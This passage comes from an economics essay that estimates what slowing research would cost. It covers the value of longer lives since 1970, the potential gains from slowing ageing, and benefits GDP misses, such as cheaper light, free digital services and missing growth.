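Almost two-thirds of the net gain came in the 1970s, when death rates fell fastest and spending grew least. For women over 65, the additional spending over the three decades exceeded the value of the years they gained, and in the 1990s the same was true for females of every age except newborns. This may be because insurers and the government pay most medical bills, so patients and doctors have little reason to refuse expensive care that does little good.

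Some of the spending paid for pain relief, better mobility and nursing care, which improve life without extending it. Murphy and Topel roughly estimated the value of such improvements by treating people with lower death rates as if they were younger. Men of 55 in 2000 had the same death rate as men of 49 in 1970, so they were assigned the quality of life of men six years younger. The resulting gains were about twice as large as those from longer life. Death rates are a weak basis for such a large estimate, since they can also fall for reasons that leave people no healthier, such as safer roads.

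### How much of the gain came from medicine?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that longer life has enormous value but rejects subtracting medical costs from it. In Bet On It's *From 0 to 50 Trillion in Two Weeks*, he objects that Murphy and Topel in effect "assume all health gains are due to medicine". They compare the whole gain in longevity with the growth in medical spending, although people also lived longer because they smoked less, drove safer cars or breathed cleaner air. Murphy and Topel acknowledge that cleaner air and water may have contributed and that they do not count what these improvements cost.

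Hanson's objection does not change the $95 trillion figure, because a year of life is worth the same whatever caused it. But it greatly reduces the net gain. If medicine produced half of the improvement, its benefits were worth $48 trillion, or $13 trillion after subtracting the additional spending. If medicine produced less than 36 per cent of the improvement, the extra care cost more than the years it added were worth, unless it also improved the quality of life.

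In *The Value of Medical Spending in the United States, 1960–2000*, Cutler, Rosen and Vijan (2006) assumed that medical care accounted for half of the increase in life expectancy. They reasoned that lower death rates from cardiovascular disease and in infancy accounted for about 90 per cent of the increase, and that earlier studies had attributed at least half of each decline to medical care. As a check, they calculated that less smoking and fewer deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide together explained 21 per cent of the increase, well below the 50 per cent they had left for non-medical causes. This is consistent with their assumption, but diet, income and pollution could still account for more than the remaining 29 per cent. On that assumption, each additional year of life cost $19,900 for a newborn over the four decades. For 65-year-olds it cost $145,000 in the 1990s, which agrees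 with Murphy and Topel's finding that the return was lowest among the old.

The most detailed evidence concerns heart disease. Death rates from it peaked in the mid-1960s and have since fallen by 60 per cent. In *The Contributions Of Prevention And Treatment To The Decline In Cardiovascular Mortality*, David Jones and Jeremy Greene recount how researchers have disagreed for forty years about the reason. The decline began about two decades before statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs, became available, which counts against a purely medical explanation.

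Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007) estimated how much each treatment and risk factor contributed to the decline in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*. For example, about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 went to hospital with a heart attack in 2000. About 84 per cent received aspirin, which reduces deaths by 15 per cent, and about 5.4 per cent of such patients would normally die within a year. Multiplying these numbers gives 696 deaths that aspirin prevented or postponed. Ford and colleagues repeated this for dozens of treatments and made similar calculations for blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other risks. If death rates had stayed at their 1980 level, about 342,000 more Americans would have died of coronary disease in 2000. Treatments explained 47 per cent of the difference and changes in risk factors 44 per cent, even though rising obesity and diabetes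 offset some of the progress.

The even split is uncertain. When Ford and colleagues set every assumption to its lowest or highest plausible value, the share due to treatment ranged from less than a fifth to nearly all of the decline. Cutler had earlier credited medical advances with as much as two-thirds of the fall in cardiovascular deaths, according to The Incidental Economist's *To what extent is health care responsible for our longer lives?*. *The Costs and Benefits of Intensive Treatment for Cardiovascular Disease* (Cutler, McClellan and Newhouse, 1998) found that much of the improvement in survival after a heart attack came from drugs such as aspirin and clot dissolvers, which cost little compared with surgery.

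Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life* Expectancy Changes, extended the analysis to other diseases and to a later period, 1990 to 2015, when life expectancy rose by 3.3 years. They studied the twelve causes of death that had changed it most, using published models where these existed and surveys of doctors or their own judgment where they did not. Some of their results were:

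| Cause of death | Years gained | Public health | Drugs | Other medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.76 | 39% | 52% | 7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.34 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| Stroke | 0.33 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Infant deaths | 0.28 | 39% | 21% | 20% |
| HIV | 0.24 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Car accidents | 0.19 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Overdose and poisoning | −0.32 | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Whole increase | 3.3 | 44% | 35% | 13% |

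"Public health" here includes almost any reduction in risk outside medical care, from seat belts to giving up cigarettes. The estimate counts overdose deaths from heroin and fentanyl, as well as from prescription opioids, against pharmaceuticals because many users had started with prescriptions. If those deaths count as a failure of public health instead, the share for public health falls from 44 to 35 per cent and the share for pharmaceuticals rises from 35 to 44 per cent.

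Medicine's total of 48 per cent is close to the half that Cutler and colleagues assumed, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cutler is an author of both studies and both rely partly on the same kind of model for heart disease. Buxbaum and colleagues, who wrote the later study, also received grants from the drug industry's trade association. They cite a much lower figure that often appears in this debate, 5 to 15 per cent, as the share of premature deaths that result from a lack of modern medical care today. That share is different from medicine's contribution to past progress. It could be low in a country where almost everyone already gets good care, even if medicine had caused most of that country's progress.

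### What research can claim

Research changed how people live as well as how they are treated, so its share of the fall in death rates differs from medicine's. Americans smoked less partly because scientists had shown that smoking kills, and WIPO's *The Global Innovation Index 2019* (2019) attributes much of the fall in heart deaths to new knowledge of risk factors. The discovery that babies are safer sleeping on their backs required no new drug or machine. Buxbaum and colleagues estimate that the fall in sudden infant deaths added about 0.11 years to life expectancy, almost as much as the fall in breast cancer deaths. In other cases, the effects of behaviour and medicine overlap. *Is the US Population Behaving Healthier?* finds that the risk of dying within ten years fell from 9.8 to 8.4 per cent among Americans aged 25 to 74 between the early 1970s and about 2000, mainly because of less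 smoking and better control of blood pressure. Blood pressure can improve through diet, pills or both.

Research should not get full credit for these changes in behaviour. Taxes and smoking bans also helped, and people who gave up cigarettes lost something they enjoyed. Murphy and Topel estimate that if the whole fall in deaths among middle-aged men had come from smokers quitting after learning of the danger, the net gain would be about half the value of the added years.

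Higher incomes may also have lowered death rates, since richer people can buy better food, housing and care. But Cutler and co-authors argued in 2006 that any sensible explanation of death rates must give scientific and technical knowledge a central role, a conclusion that *The impact of biomedical innovation on US mortality, 1999–2019* cites. And if higher incomes did lengthen lives, research would deserve part of the credit because it helped raise incomes.

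Many of the gains came from using old discoveries more widely, so a slowdown in research would not have forfeited all of them. The US Surgeon General reported on the harms of smoking in 1964, so Americans could still have learned of them if research had halted in 1970. But that halt would have prevented or delayed the HIV drugs. Of the fall in American HIV deaths between their peak in the mid-1990s and 2015, 71 per cent came in 1996 and 1997, just as combination therapy became widely available. In their $8.2 trillion estimate for cutting the NIH, Cutler and Glaeser treat the 48 per cent as the contribution of new treatments, but it includes wider use of existing ones, such as the statins already on sale in 1990.

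Research can reasonably be credited with about half of the gains after 1970, as a central estimate, though anything from a third to two-thirds would fit the evidence. At one half, research was worth about $1.6 trillion a year before medical costs. Subtracting the whole increase in medical spending still leaves a net benefit of $13 trillion over the three decades. By comparison, if the United States had spent about $60 billion a year on medical research from 1970, as it did in the early 2000s, the cost by 2000 would have been about $3 trillion, including interest at 3.5 per cent. At a share of one third, the increase in medical spending would have cancelled the entire measured benefit, and only improvements in the quality of life, which these figures leave out, would remain to offset the cost of the research.

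## Slower ageing and cures for major diseases

The method used to value past gains in longevity can also value future medical progress, which restrictions on research put at risk. Murphy and Topel estimate that a permanent 1 per cent fall in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion to current and future Americans, and that a cure, if one is possible, would be worth about $50 trillion. A 10 per cent fall in deaths from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion, of which cardiovascular disease accounts for $5.7 trillion and cancer for $4.7 trillion.

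These figures leave out the cost of developing treatments and providing them to patients. The research cost is small by comparison. A federal health research budget of $28 billion a year, continued forever, has a present value of a little under $1 trillion at a 3 per cent discount rate. A 1 per cent fall in deaths from both cancer and cardiovascular disease would be worth about as much. The cost of providing treatment could be much larger, as the growth of American medical spending after 1970 showed.

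A cancer cure would leave people as likely as before to develop heart disease or dementia. Some biologists therefore want to slow ageing itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *The Biology of Aging* (2025) describes ageing as a decline in function and in the ability to recover from stresses such as wounds and infections, along with a growing susceptibility to disease and death. One of the main causes of ageing is damage that builds up in cells and molecules.

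### Longer life, better health or slower ageing

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, adapted Murphy and Topel's model to compare different ways of improving old age. They set the average value of a statistical life between 25 and 65 at $11.5 million. Americans in the model can expect to live 78.9 years, equivalent to 68.5 years in full health. The yearly risk of death at age a is

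μ(a) = M × e^(β(a − T))

where T is 97.6 years, M is the risk at that age (about 0.33) and β is 0.0966. This means that the risk doubles about every seven years. Disabilities also build up exponentially with age. A medical advance flattens or shifts one or both of these curves, and the model calculates what a person would pay for the change.

Scott and colleagues name their scenarios after fictional characters. The Struldbruggs of *Gulliver's Travels* live forever but keep ageing, so in their scenario people live longer while their health declines at the usual rate. Dorian Gray keeps his youthful looks until he dies, so in his, health improves but life gets no longer. In the Peter Pan scenario, damage accumulates more slowly, and people both live longer and stay healthier. The table shows what people of different ages would pay for one more year, when the advance stretches the curves to later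 ages:

| Gain | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 | Tenth such gain, age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of life, health declining as usual | $142,000 | $199,000 | $258,000 | $288,000 | $149,000 |
| One more year of healthy life, same lifespan | $329,000 | $430,000 | $537,000 | $654,000 | $332,000 |
| One more year of life through slower ageing | $263,000 | $334,000 | $379,000 | $380,000 | $286,000 |

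Older people would pay more because they would enjoy the benefit sooner and are more likely to live long enough to get it. The first year of better health is worth about twice as much as the first year of longer life in declining health. Further gains are worth less, but their value falls more slowly with slower ageing. For a 40-year-old, the tenth gain from slower ageing is worth 14 per cent less than the first, compared with 23 per cent less for better health alone. This is because slower ageing improves both health and longevity, and each makes the other more valuable.

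Slowing ageing enough to raise life expectancy by one year is worth $37.6 trillion across the American population of 2017 and future births, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people already alive. Adding ten years is worth $366.8 trillion. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, that is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, or a third of American GDP in 2019. In *Economic Case for Curbing Aging*, an article for the venture capital firm a16z, Scott puts the one-year gain at about $700 billion a year, or just over 3 per cent of GDP. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (2023), by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, extends the calculation to a range of countries and finds that each added year of life expectancy is worth about 4 to 5 per cent of GDP annually. These percentages compare the value of better health with national income and are not forecasts of GDP growth.

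The totals are less reliable than the comparisons between scenarios. The lowest value the model reports for the one-year slowdown at any age is $179,000 per person, for a newborn. Applying that value to all of the roughly 325 million people living in the United States in 2017 gives $58 trillion, about twice the published $29.7 trillion. The main text of the article does not explain the difference. Scott and colleagues warn that their dollar values are sensitive to the model's settings, but consider the relative importance of different treatments more robust.

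### Slower ageing against single cures

Old people often have several diseases at once, and progress against one disease raises the value of progress against the next. Slower ageing would have the full benefit of this effect because it would reduce the risk of all these diseases together.

Scott and colleagues illustrate this with metformin, a common diabetes drug. They took its effects from a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, whose average age was 75. After five years of treatment, the men's risk of cancer was 0.32 times what it would otherwise have been. The equivalent figures were 0.33 for cardiovascular disease, 0.52 for dementia, 0.29 for depression and 0.58 for diseases related to frailty. Applied to all Americans from the age of 75, these effects would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years. A draft of the article, Ellison, Scott and Sinclair (2021), in *All's Well That Ages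 Well*, compares the value of the drug with that of complete cures:

| Treatment | Value at age 40 | Value at age 60 | Value at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin from age 75 | $429,000 | $698,000 | $1,366,000 |
| Metformin from age 50 | $1,623,000 | $2,204,000 | $2,337,000 |
| Cure for cancer | $749,000 | $841,000 | $437,000 |
| Cure for cardiovascular disease | $929,000 | $1,139,000 | $1,124,000 |
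| Cure for dementia | $156,000 | $247,000 | $397,000 |

This study is weak evidence that metformin prevents two-thirds of all cancers, which would make it one of the greatest discoveries in medicine. The men did not receive the drug at random, so those who took it may have been healthier to begin with. The effect may also be smaller in women, younger people and people without diabetes. The values are roughly proportional to the drug's effects, so readers can scale them down. If metformin were a tenth as effective as it appeared in the study, taking it from age 50 would be worth about $162,000 to a 40-year-old, roughly as much as a cure for dementia and less than a quarter as much as a cure for cancer.

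Whether slower ageing is worth more than a cure depends on how much ageing slows. For a 40-year-old, a cancer cure is worth more than twice as much as the first year of life gained through slower ageing, so slower ageing would have to add more than two years of life to be worth more than the cure.

Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, reached a similar conclusion about the benefits of broad progress without using money values. They sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm. Eliminating the diseases that mainly affect infants would add 3.3 years to global life expectancy, while eliminating those whose burden keeps rising with age would add 17.4 years. Compared with reducing these age-related diseases by a quarter, halving them would produce about 2.2 times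 as much additional healthy life by 2050, and eliminating them would produce 5.9 times as much, because each improvement leaves more old people alive to benefit from the next. Even if they were eliminated, average life expectancy would be only a little over 90, far below the lifespans of over a thousand years that appear in some arguments about superintelligence.

### A tenfold difference between estimates

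Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013), in *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, had earlier valued slower ageing at $7.1 trillion. They simulated the health, disability and medical spending of Americans over 50 until 2060. In one scenario, new cases of cancer fall by a quarter between 2010 and 2030. In another, new cases of heart disease fall by the same proportion. In a third, ageing slows gradually over the same 20 years. By 2030, a 51-year-old can expect to live 1.1 years longer in the cancer scenario, 0.8 years longer in the heart disease scenario and 2.2 years longer if ageing slows. Slower ageing's advantage comes partly from the size of the improvement they assumed, and they did not estimate the cost of achieving any of the three scenarios.

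The closest result from Scott and colleagues is $75 trillion for two added years, more than ten times the estimate from Goldman and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from how the two groups value the gains and whom they count. Goldman and colleagues value each added quality-adjusted life year at $100,000, discount at 3 per cent and count only people over 50. Scott and colleagues use a much higher value of life and include younger people and future generations. Their estimate falls to $21 trillion when they use a similar discount rate and value of life and count only people over 50. They attribute the remaining difference to timing, since ageing slows at once in their model but over 20 years in Goldman and colleagues' model.

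The $7.1 trillion figure is better understood as a low estimate, because it leaves out younger people and future generations, who make up most of those who would benefit from a permanent advance. But the $75 trillion figure assumes that everyone gets the treatment immediately, which no real drug has achieved.

### Evidence that ageing can be slowed

Biologists have lengthened the lives of invertebrates and mammals by altering genes, reducing food intake and changing hormone levels. Goldman and colleagues note that these methods are unlikely to work directly in people, although they may lead to ones that do.

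There is much less evidence from humans. Researchers designed the Targeting Aging with Metformin trial to test whether metformin delays several diseases of old age, and Scott and colleagues were still waiting for its results in 2021. The American Federation for Aging Research's *Scholar-in-Residence Raiany Romanni-Klein, PhD, launches interactive Silverlinings.bio tool* still refers to a future study as probably the first clinical trial with ageing itself as the endpoint. Contrary Research's *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (2026) covers a trial of ER-100, a gene therapy intended to return old cells to a younger state, and describes earlier approaches that disappointed. One used telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes. It let human cells in a dish divide indefinitely, but most of the work never got beyond the laboratory.

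Researchers can now estimate how fast a person is ageing from chemical marks on their DNA, which could make trials shorter. *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* (Felizzi, 2026) uses one such test, DunedinPACE, in which 1 is the normal pace. Its most cautious scenario lowers the pace by 0.01, based on a trial of reduced calorie intake. In its most optimistic scenario, people keep their pace at 1 from the age of 50, and the benefit is worth up to 3.2 million Swiss francs per person. No treatment has been shown to keep the pace at 1, and a better score on the test might not lead to a longer life.

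There may also be no single ageing process to slow. Ashwin and colleagues caution that they grouped ageing-related diseases on purely statistical grounds, which does not imply that the diseases share a cause or that medicine could change such a cause.

### From a prize to a cost of delay

A large prize does not by itself make a restriction costly, since the research might fail or the restriction might delay it only briefly. Suppose that a breakthrough would be worth V when it arrived, that it would arrive in T years with probability p, and that a restriction would make it d years late. At a discount rate of r, the expected loss is

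p × V × [1 / (1 + r)^T − 1 / (1 + r)^(T + d)]

For a treatment that slows ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy, V is $37.6 trillion. If the treatment has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 20 years, the restriction delays it by five years and the discount rate is 2 per cent, the expression in brackets is 0.063 and the expected loss is about $240 billion. This calculation assumes that the breakthrough is equally valuable whenever it arrives, which is reasonable here because Scott and colleagues value a further one-year slowdown in 2050 at $36.9 trillion.

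The loss falls to $24 billion if the chance of success is 1 per cent, and to $50 billion if foreign laboratories would make up all but one year of the delay. It is about $54 billion using Goldman and colleagues' estimate of $7.1 trillion and their 3 per cent discount rate, and $2.3 trillion for a treatment that adds ten years. The chance of success matters as much as the value of a successful treatment, and no trial so far gives a firm basis for estimating that chance.

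Even the lowest of these losses is large compared with current spending. The NIH spends 0.56 per cent of its budget, or roughly $270 million a year, on the biology of ageing, according to Fitt Insider (2026). The same article reports an estimate from Romanni-Klein's economic model that slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American GDP and save 1.72 million lives by 2050. Romanni-Klein interviewed 102 scientists about likely timelines and costs, but scientists' forecasts about their own field may be too hopeful.

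### Pensions, access and ability to pay

Goldman and colleagues calculate that slower ageing would add about $420 billion to yearly American spending on pensions and health care for the old and poor by 2060. Raising the eligibility age for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from 65 to 68 and the normal pension age from 67 to 68 would more than cover the cost. These changes would be easier to justify if 67-year-olds were healthier than they are now. Pensions are a transfer from taxpayers to pensioners, so it would be a mistake to subtract them in full from the benefits to society. Additional medical care does use up resources, and the $37.6 trillion does not allow for it.

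An older population may also produce less. *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth* (Maestas, Mullen and Powell, 2023) found that each 10 per cent increase in the share of Americans aged 60 or over reduced GDP per person by 5.5 per cent, but those people aged at the normal rate. *Sustaining Growth in an Aging World* (Gruss and Noureldin, 2025) estimates that better health among people over 50 could add about 0.4 percentage points a year to global growth until 2050 by improving their work prospects. Savings on care are a weaker argument for slower ageing. In Felizzi's most optimistic scenario, they come to 131,608 francs per person over 40 years, about 4 per cent of the value to the person, and the cost of testing twice a year would offset up to 48,000 francs of that.

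Rich people might get the treatments first. *Aging is not a disease* (2026) points out that income already affects who dies of age-related diseases and who can afford care. Scott and colleagues agree that expensive treatments would raise serious problems of access, which their model leaves out. But delay would not necessarily help the poor, since Ashwin and colleagues find that ageing-related diseases are now the largest lifetime health burden for a newborn in every group of countries, although they only narrowly exceed infant diseases in the poorest. A cheap drug such as metformin could reach most of the world, but a gene therapy might not for decades.

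The largest totals also apply willingness to pay to gains far larger than the small changes in risk from which economists measured it. In the model of Scott and colleagues, a 40-year-old would pay about $3.1 million for ten more years of life through slower ageing, which is more than the $2.7 million that someone on $60,000 a year earns in 45 years. The model includes the value of free time, which people cannot use to pay for treatment, so the $367 trillion measures how much people would benefit, not an amount they could raise. Counting years of life avoids this problem. One more year for each of 340 million Americans is 340 million years of life, about four times the number that Cutler and Glaeser calculated would be lost through a 43 per cent cut to the NIH.

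## Lighting, free digital services and other gains that GDP misses

Longer life is probably the largest benefit of research that GDP leaves out, but there are others. GDP adds up what buyers pay for the goods and services a country produces, so it misses consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price. A free search engine adds nothing to consumer spending, however often people use it. Statisticians also understate GDP growth when they overstate inflation.

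Inflation is hard to measure when the goods themselves change. In *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) imagine a shopper who can order from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears, Roebuck catalogue. Official price indices imply that the shopper would need more than ten times as much money to live equally well from the 1993 catalogue. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would accept three to seven times as much, because the 1893 catalogue has cheap trousers but no video recorders.

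New products also enter the consumer price index late. In the 1990s American statisticians took five years on average to add a new item, and longer for a new kind of product. They had not added cars until 1935, although quality-adjusted car prices had been falling by about 5 per cent a year since 1906, after inflation. When they do add a product, they treat the whole price difference between it and the old item as a difference in quality. Suppose an evening's light costs 10 cents with gas and 5 cents with electricity. A household that switches pays half as much for the same light, but the index stays flat if neither price changes that month.

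Not every new product makes people better off, however. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that shoppers would have stopped buying Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios only at about twice the actual price, and that the price index for cereal might be as much as 25 per cent too high because it ignored the gains from new cereals. Bresnahan and Gordon are more cautious, arguing that people eat a new cereal in place of an old one, and that those who switch to longer skirts one year and shorter ones the next are no better off.

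### The price of light

Nordhaus chose lighting to test the price indices because people have always wanted light and a light meter can measure it. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire and recorded its flickering light for the three hours it lasted. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil and found that an eggcup of oil burned all day, and more brightly than the wood. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, the unit of brightness, and a modern bulb gives off almost a hundred times as many.

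To compare periods with different money, or none, Nordhaus expressed the price of light in working time:

hours of work = cost of 1,000 lumen-hours ÷ hourly wage

For prehistory he used the time needed to gather the wood. The table combines his results from Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* with the BBC's account of what a 60-hour week of work would buy:

| Period and source of light | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Light from 60 hours of work |
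|---|---|---|
| Prehistory, wood fire | 58 | A modern bulb for 54 minutes |
| 1800, candles | 5.4 | One candle for 2 hours 20 minutes every evening for a year |
| 1900, carbon filament bulb | 0.22 | A bright bulb for 10 days without a break |
| 1992, compact fluorescent bulb | 0.00012 | A bright bulb for 52 years without a break |

Between 1800 and 1992, the cost of a given amount of light fell from more than half a day's work to less than half a second's. Its price, unadjusted for inflation, fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Nordhaus compared this price with an index of the prices of the fuels people burned, which is closer to the conventional method. The two diverged by 3.6 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of about a thousand over 192 years. The fuel index would therefore have roughly tripled while the price of light fell.

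Nordhaus then estimated how much similar errors for other goods would change the history of wages. He sorted goods into three groups, from those that had hardly changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care, and guessed at the error for each group. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. The rise is 40-fold with his low estimate of the error and 190-fold with his high estimate. By these estimates, official figures missed an average of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of real wage growth a year.

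Charles Hulten, another economist, worked out what these numbers imply for incomes in 1800. Americans had an average disposable income of about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing by 13 gives an income in 1800 of $1,300 in the same dollars, but dividing by 40 gives $430 and dividing by 190 gives $90. Bresnahan and Gordon find the last two figures hard to believe. A thousand times as much light does not make anyone a thousand times better off, and people in 1800 had arranged their lives around the light they had.

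The same percentage fall in price is also worth less as a good gets cheaper. A household that burns one bright bulb for five hours every evening uses about two million lumen-hours a year. Paying for that light took about 440 hours of work at the 1900 price and about 14 minutes at the 1992 price. If slower research had left light twice as expensive, the 1900 household would have had to work another 440 hours or, more likely, use less light, while the 1992 household would have had to work another 14 minutes. A price index would show the same percentage loss in both cases.

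Electric light also spared people the work of trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and it gave them evenings in which they could read, sew or see friends. Neither GDP nor Nordhaus's series of light prices records these benefits, but people would have lost some of them if the light bulb had been invented later.

### What people would ask to give up search engines

Free digital services have no price to track, so researchers have asked users what they would accept to go without them. MIT Sloan reported on experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered participants a stated sum to give up a service for a set period. The sum varied between participants, and the share who accepted each sum gives a demand curve. The median valuation is the sum at which half accept. Some of the offers were real, and those participants got the money only if they stayed off the service.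 The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

The answers for whole categories of services were much higher. The median user wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 without email and $3,648 without digital maps. Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) describes the figure for search as hard to believe. Its author, an economist, put his own value for digital maps close to zero because he did not know how to use them. If 200 million Americans each valued search at $17,530, the total would be $3.5 trillion a year, about what Murphy and Topel calculated for the whole fall in American death rates after 1970.

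Part of the explanation is the form of the question. People can demand more to give something up than they could ever pay to get it, because their means limit only what they can pay. The answers also depend on what else is available. A person who loses only email can still send messages in other ways, so the separate valuations do not add up to the value of the internet. Behaviour in real markets gives firmer evidence, where data on it exist. For example, *How much is social media worth?* cites a finding that eBay's users gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total.

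These experiments measure the loss from a sudden withdrawal, which is a greater problem for estimating the effect of a slowdown. People who lose search engines today no longer have telephone directories or remember how to use a library catalogue. If search engines had arrived ten years later, people would have kept using the older tools in the meantime and missed search much less. Bresnahan and Gordon make the same point about cars. A modern suburb is almost unusable without a car, but the grandparents of its residents lived within walking distance of shops. The amounts measured in the experiments are therefore better for estimating the loss from a ban on something people already use than from a delay in something new.

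AI chatbots have been available for only a few years, so users have had less time to reorganise their lives around them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults what they would accept to lose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for one month:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
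| Median valuation per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Each yearly total is the mean monthly valuation multiplied by twelve and by the number of users. The mean is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users who value the tools very highly account for most of the total. If every user had the median valuation, the surplus in March 2026 would have been about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* found that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and that the total was now growing mainly because more people were using the tools.

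### Growth missed when new businesses replace old ones

Errors in price indices also affect ordinary paid goods and services. When a product disappears, statisticians usually assume that its price would have changed in line with the prices of surviving products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, argue that this misses growth, because a product often disappears when a competitor replaces it with something better.

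In their example, 80 per cent of products do not change and rise in price by 4 per cent. Another 10 per cent are improved versions from the same producer, and their prices fall by 6 per cent after allowing for quality. The last 10 per cent improve equally, but a new producer makes them. True inflation is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × (−6%) = 2%

Statisticians who leave out the last group get

8/9 × 4% + 1/9 × (−6%) = 2.9%

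If total spending grows by 4 per cent, true growth is 2 per cent, but the official figure is 1.1 per cent.

To estimate the real error, Aghion and colleagues used the market share of businesses that survive from one year to the next. If new shops and factories offered no better value than the old ones, the survivors would keep their share. The growth that statisticians miss is

missing growth = log(S₁ / S₂) ÷ (σ − 1)

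where S₁ and S₂ are the survivors' market shares in the first and second year, and σ measures how readily customers switch for a better deal. If σ is 3 and the survivors' share falls by 1 per cent, statisticians have missed about half a percentage point of growth.

Using American employment data as a stand-in for market share gives an estimate of 0.54 percentage points of missed productivity growth a year, on average, from 1983 to 2013. Adding this to the official rate of 1.87 per cent gives total growth of 2.41 per cent, of which the missed part is more than a fifth. By 2013 productivity was about 18 per cent higher, relative to 1983, than official figures showed. The estimate ranges from 0.43 to 0.72 points under somewhat different values of σ, and falls to 0.23 if new businesses count from their first year instead of after five years. A separate method that follows whole companies gives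 about one point a year.

Not all of this missing growth counts as a loss from restricting research. More than 60 per cent of it came from hotels, restaurants and shops, perhaps because large national chains were opening new branches, and very little came from manufacturing. A ban on biological research would not stop a chain from opening restaurants. The chains depended on computers and other inventions, so some of this growth would be lost in a general halt to research, but no one has estimated how much.

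Missing growth explains only about a tenth of the productivity slowdown after 2005. Growth was higher than reported both before and after that year, but official annual productivity growth fell by 1.7 percentage points while missing growth rose by only 0.17 points. This weakens the common argument that progress only seems to have slowed because the gains have moved into free or fast-improving products that statisticians cannot see. Missing growth in the information sector more than doubled, but that sector employs too few people to change the total much. Aghion and colleagues also cite work by Syverson and by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, who concluded that errors in measuring information technology cannot account for the slowdown.

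### The share that innovators keep

Officials who use a company's lost profit as the cost of banning its product are likely to understate the loss, because innovators keep only a small share of the value they create. Nordhaus estimated that share at about 2.2 per cent in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which compared productivity gains in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 with the extra profits that companies made from them. Innovators captured about 7 per cent of the benefit at first, and imitation and competition then eroded their profits by about 20 per cent a year.

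At that average, a restriction that costs companies $1 billion in profits costs society about $45 billion, and customers bear nearly all of it. The companies will lobby against the restriction, but customers are unlikely to protest about a product they have never heard of. According to early figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in US revenue from it. The companies therefore received about 7 per cent of the combined total, before costs.

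The 2.2 per cent is an average over many products and would not suit a drug with a long patent. It is also calculated as if all productivity growth came from innovators. If half of that growth had come from other sources, such as workers getting better at their jobs, the innovators' share would double. Most of the other 98 per cent is already counted in GDP, because when competition lowers the price of an existing product, the price index falls and measured output rises. An analyst who has estimated the loss of GDP from a slowdown should therefore not multiply it by 45.

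### Harms that GDP also misses

New technology also does damage that GDP leaves out, and a slowdown would prevent or postpone some of it. GDP includes a factory's full output without subtracting anything for the illness its smoke causes. Bresnahan and Gordon think pollution in American cities grew worse from the start of industrialisation until some point in the twentieth century, so early growth was less beneficial than it looked. Since the Second World War, cleaner fuels and government regulation have greatly improved city air. GDP mostly misses this benefit, which depended partly on new technology such as devices that clean exhaust gases. Carbon dioxide, however, has continued to build up in the atmosphere.

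Addiction undermines the estimates of consumer surplus more directly. A heavy smoker would demand a large sum to go a month without cigarettes, and a choice experiment would record that sum as a benefit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Other users stay mainly because their friends do. Bursztyn and colleagues found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that students wanted payment to quit TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their university quit, themselves included. For such a service, the usual experiment can show a large benefit when the true effect is a loss. This objection applies less to search engines and maps, because their users' main reason for using them is not that their friends do.

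Workers can also lose when a new product destroys the business that employed them. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling companies and found that their earnings were still about 25 per cent lower several years later. Not all of those companies had failed because of new technology. GDP includes the lost earnings but offsets them dollar for dollar against other people's gains, and it leaves out the distress of losing a career. Slower change would let more of these workers reach retirement before their jobs disappeared. A government could also compensate them directly, which would usually cost society less than giving up the invention.

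## Drug approval in the United States since 1962

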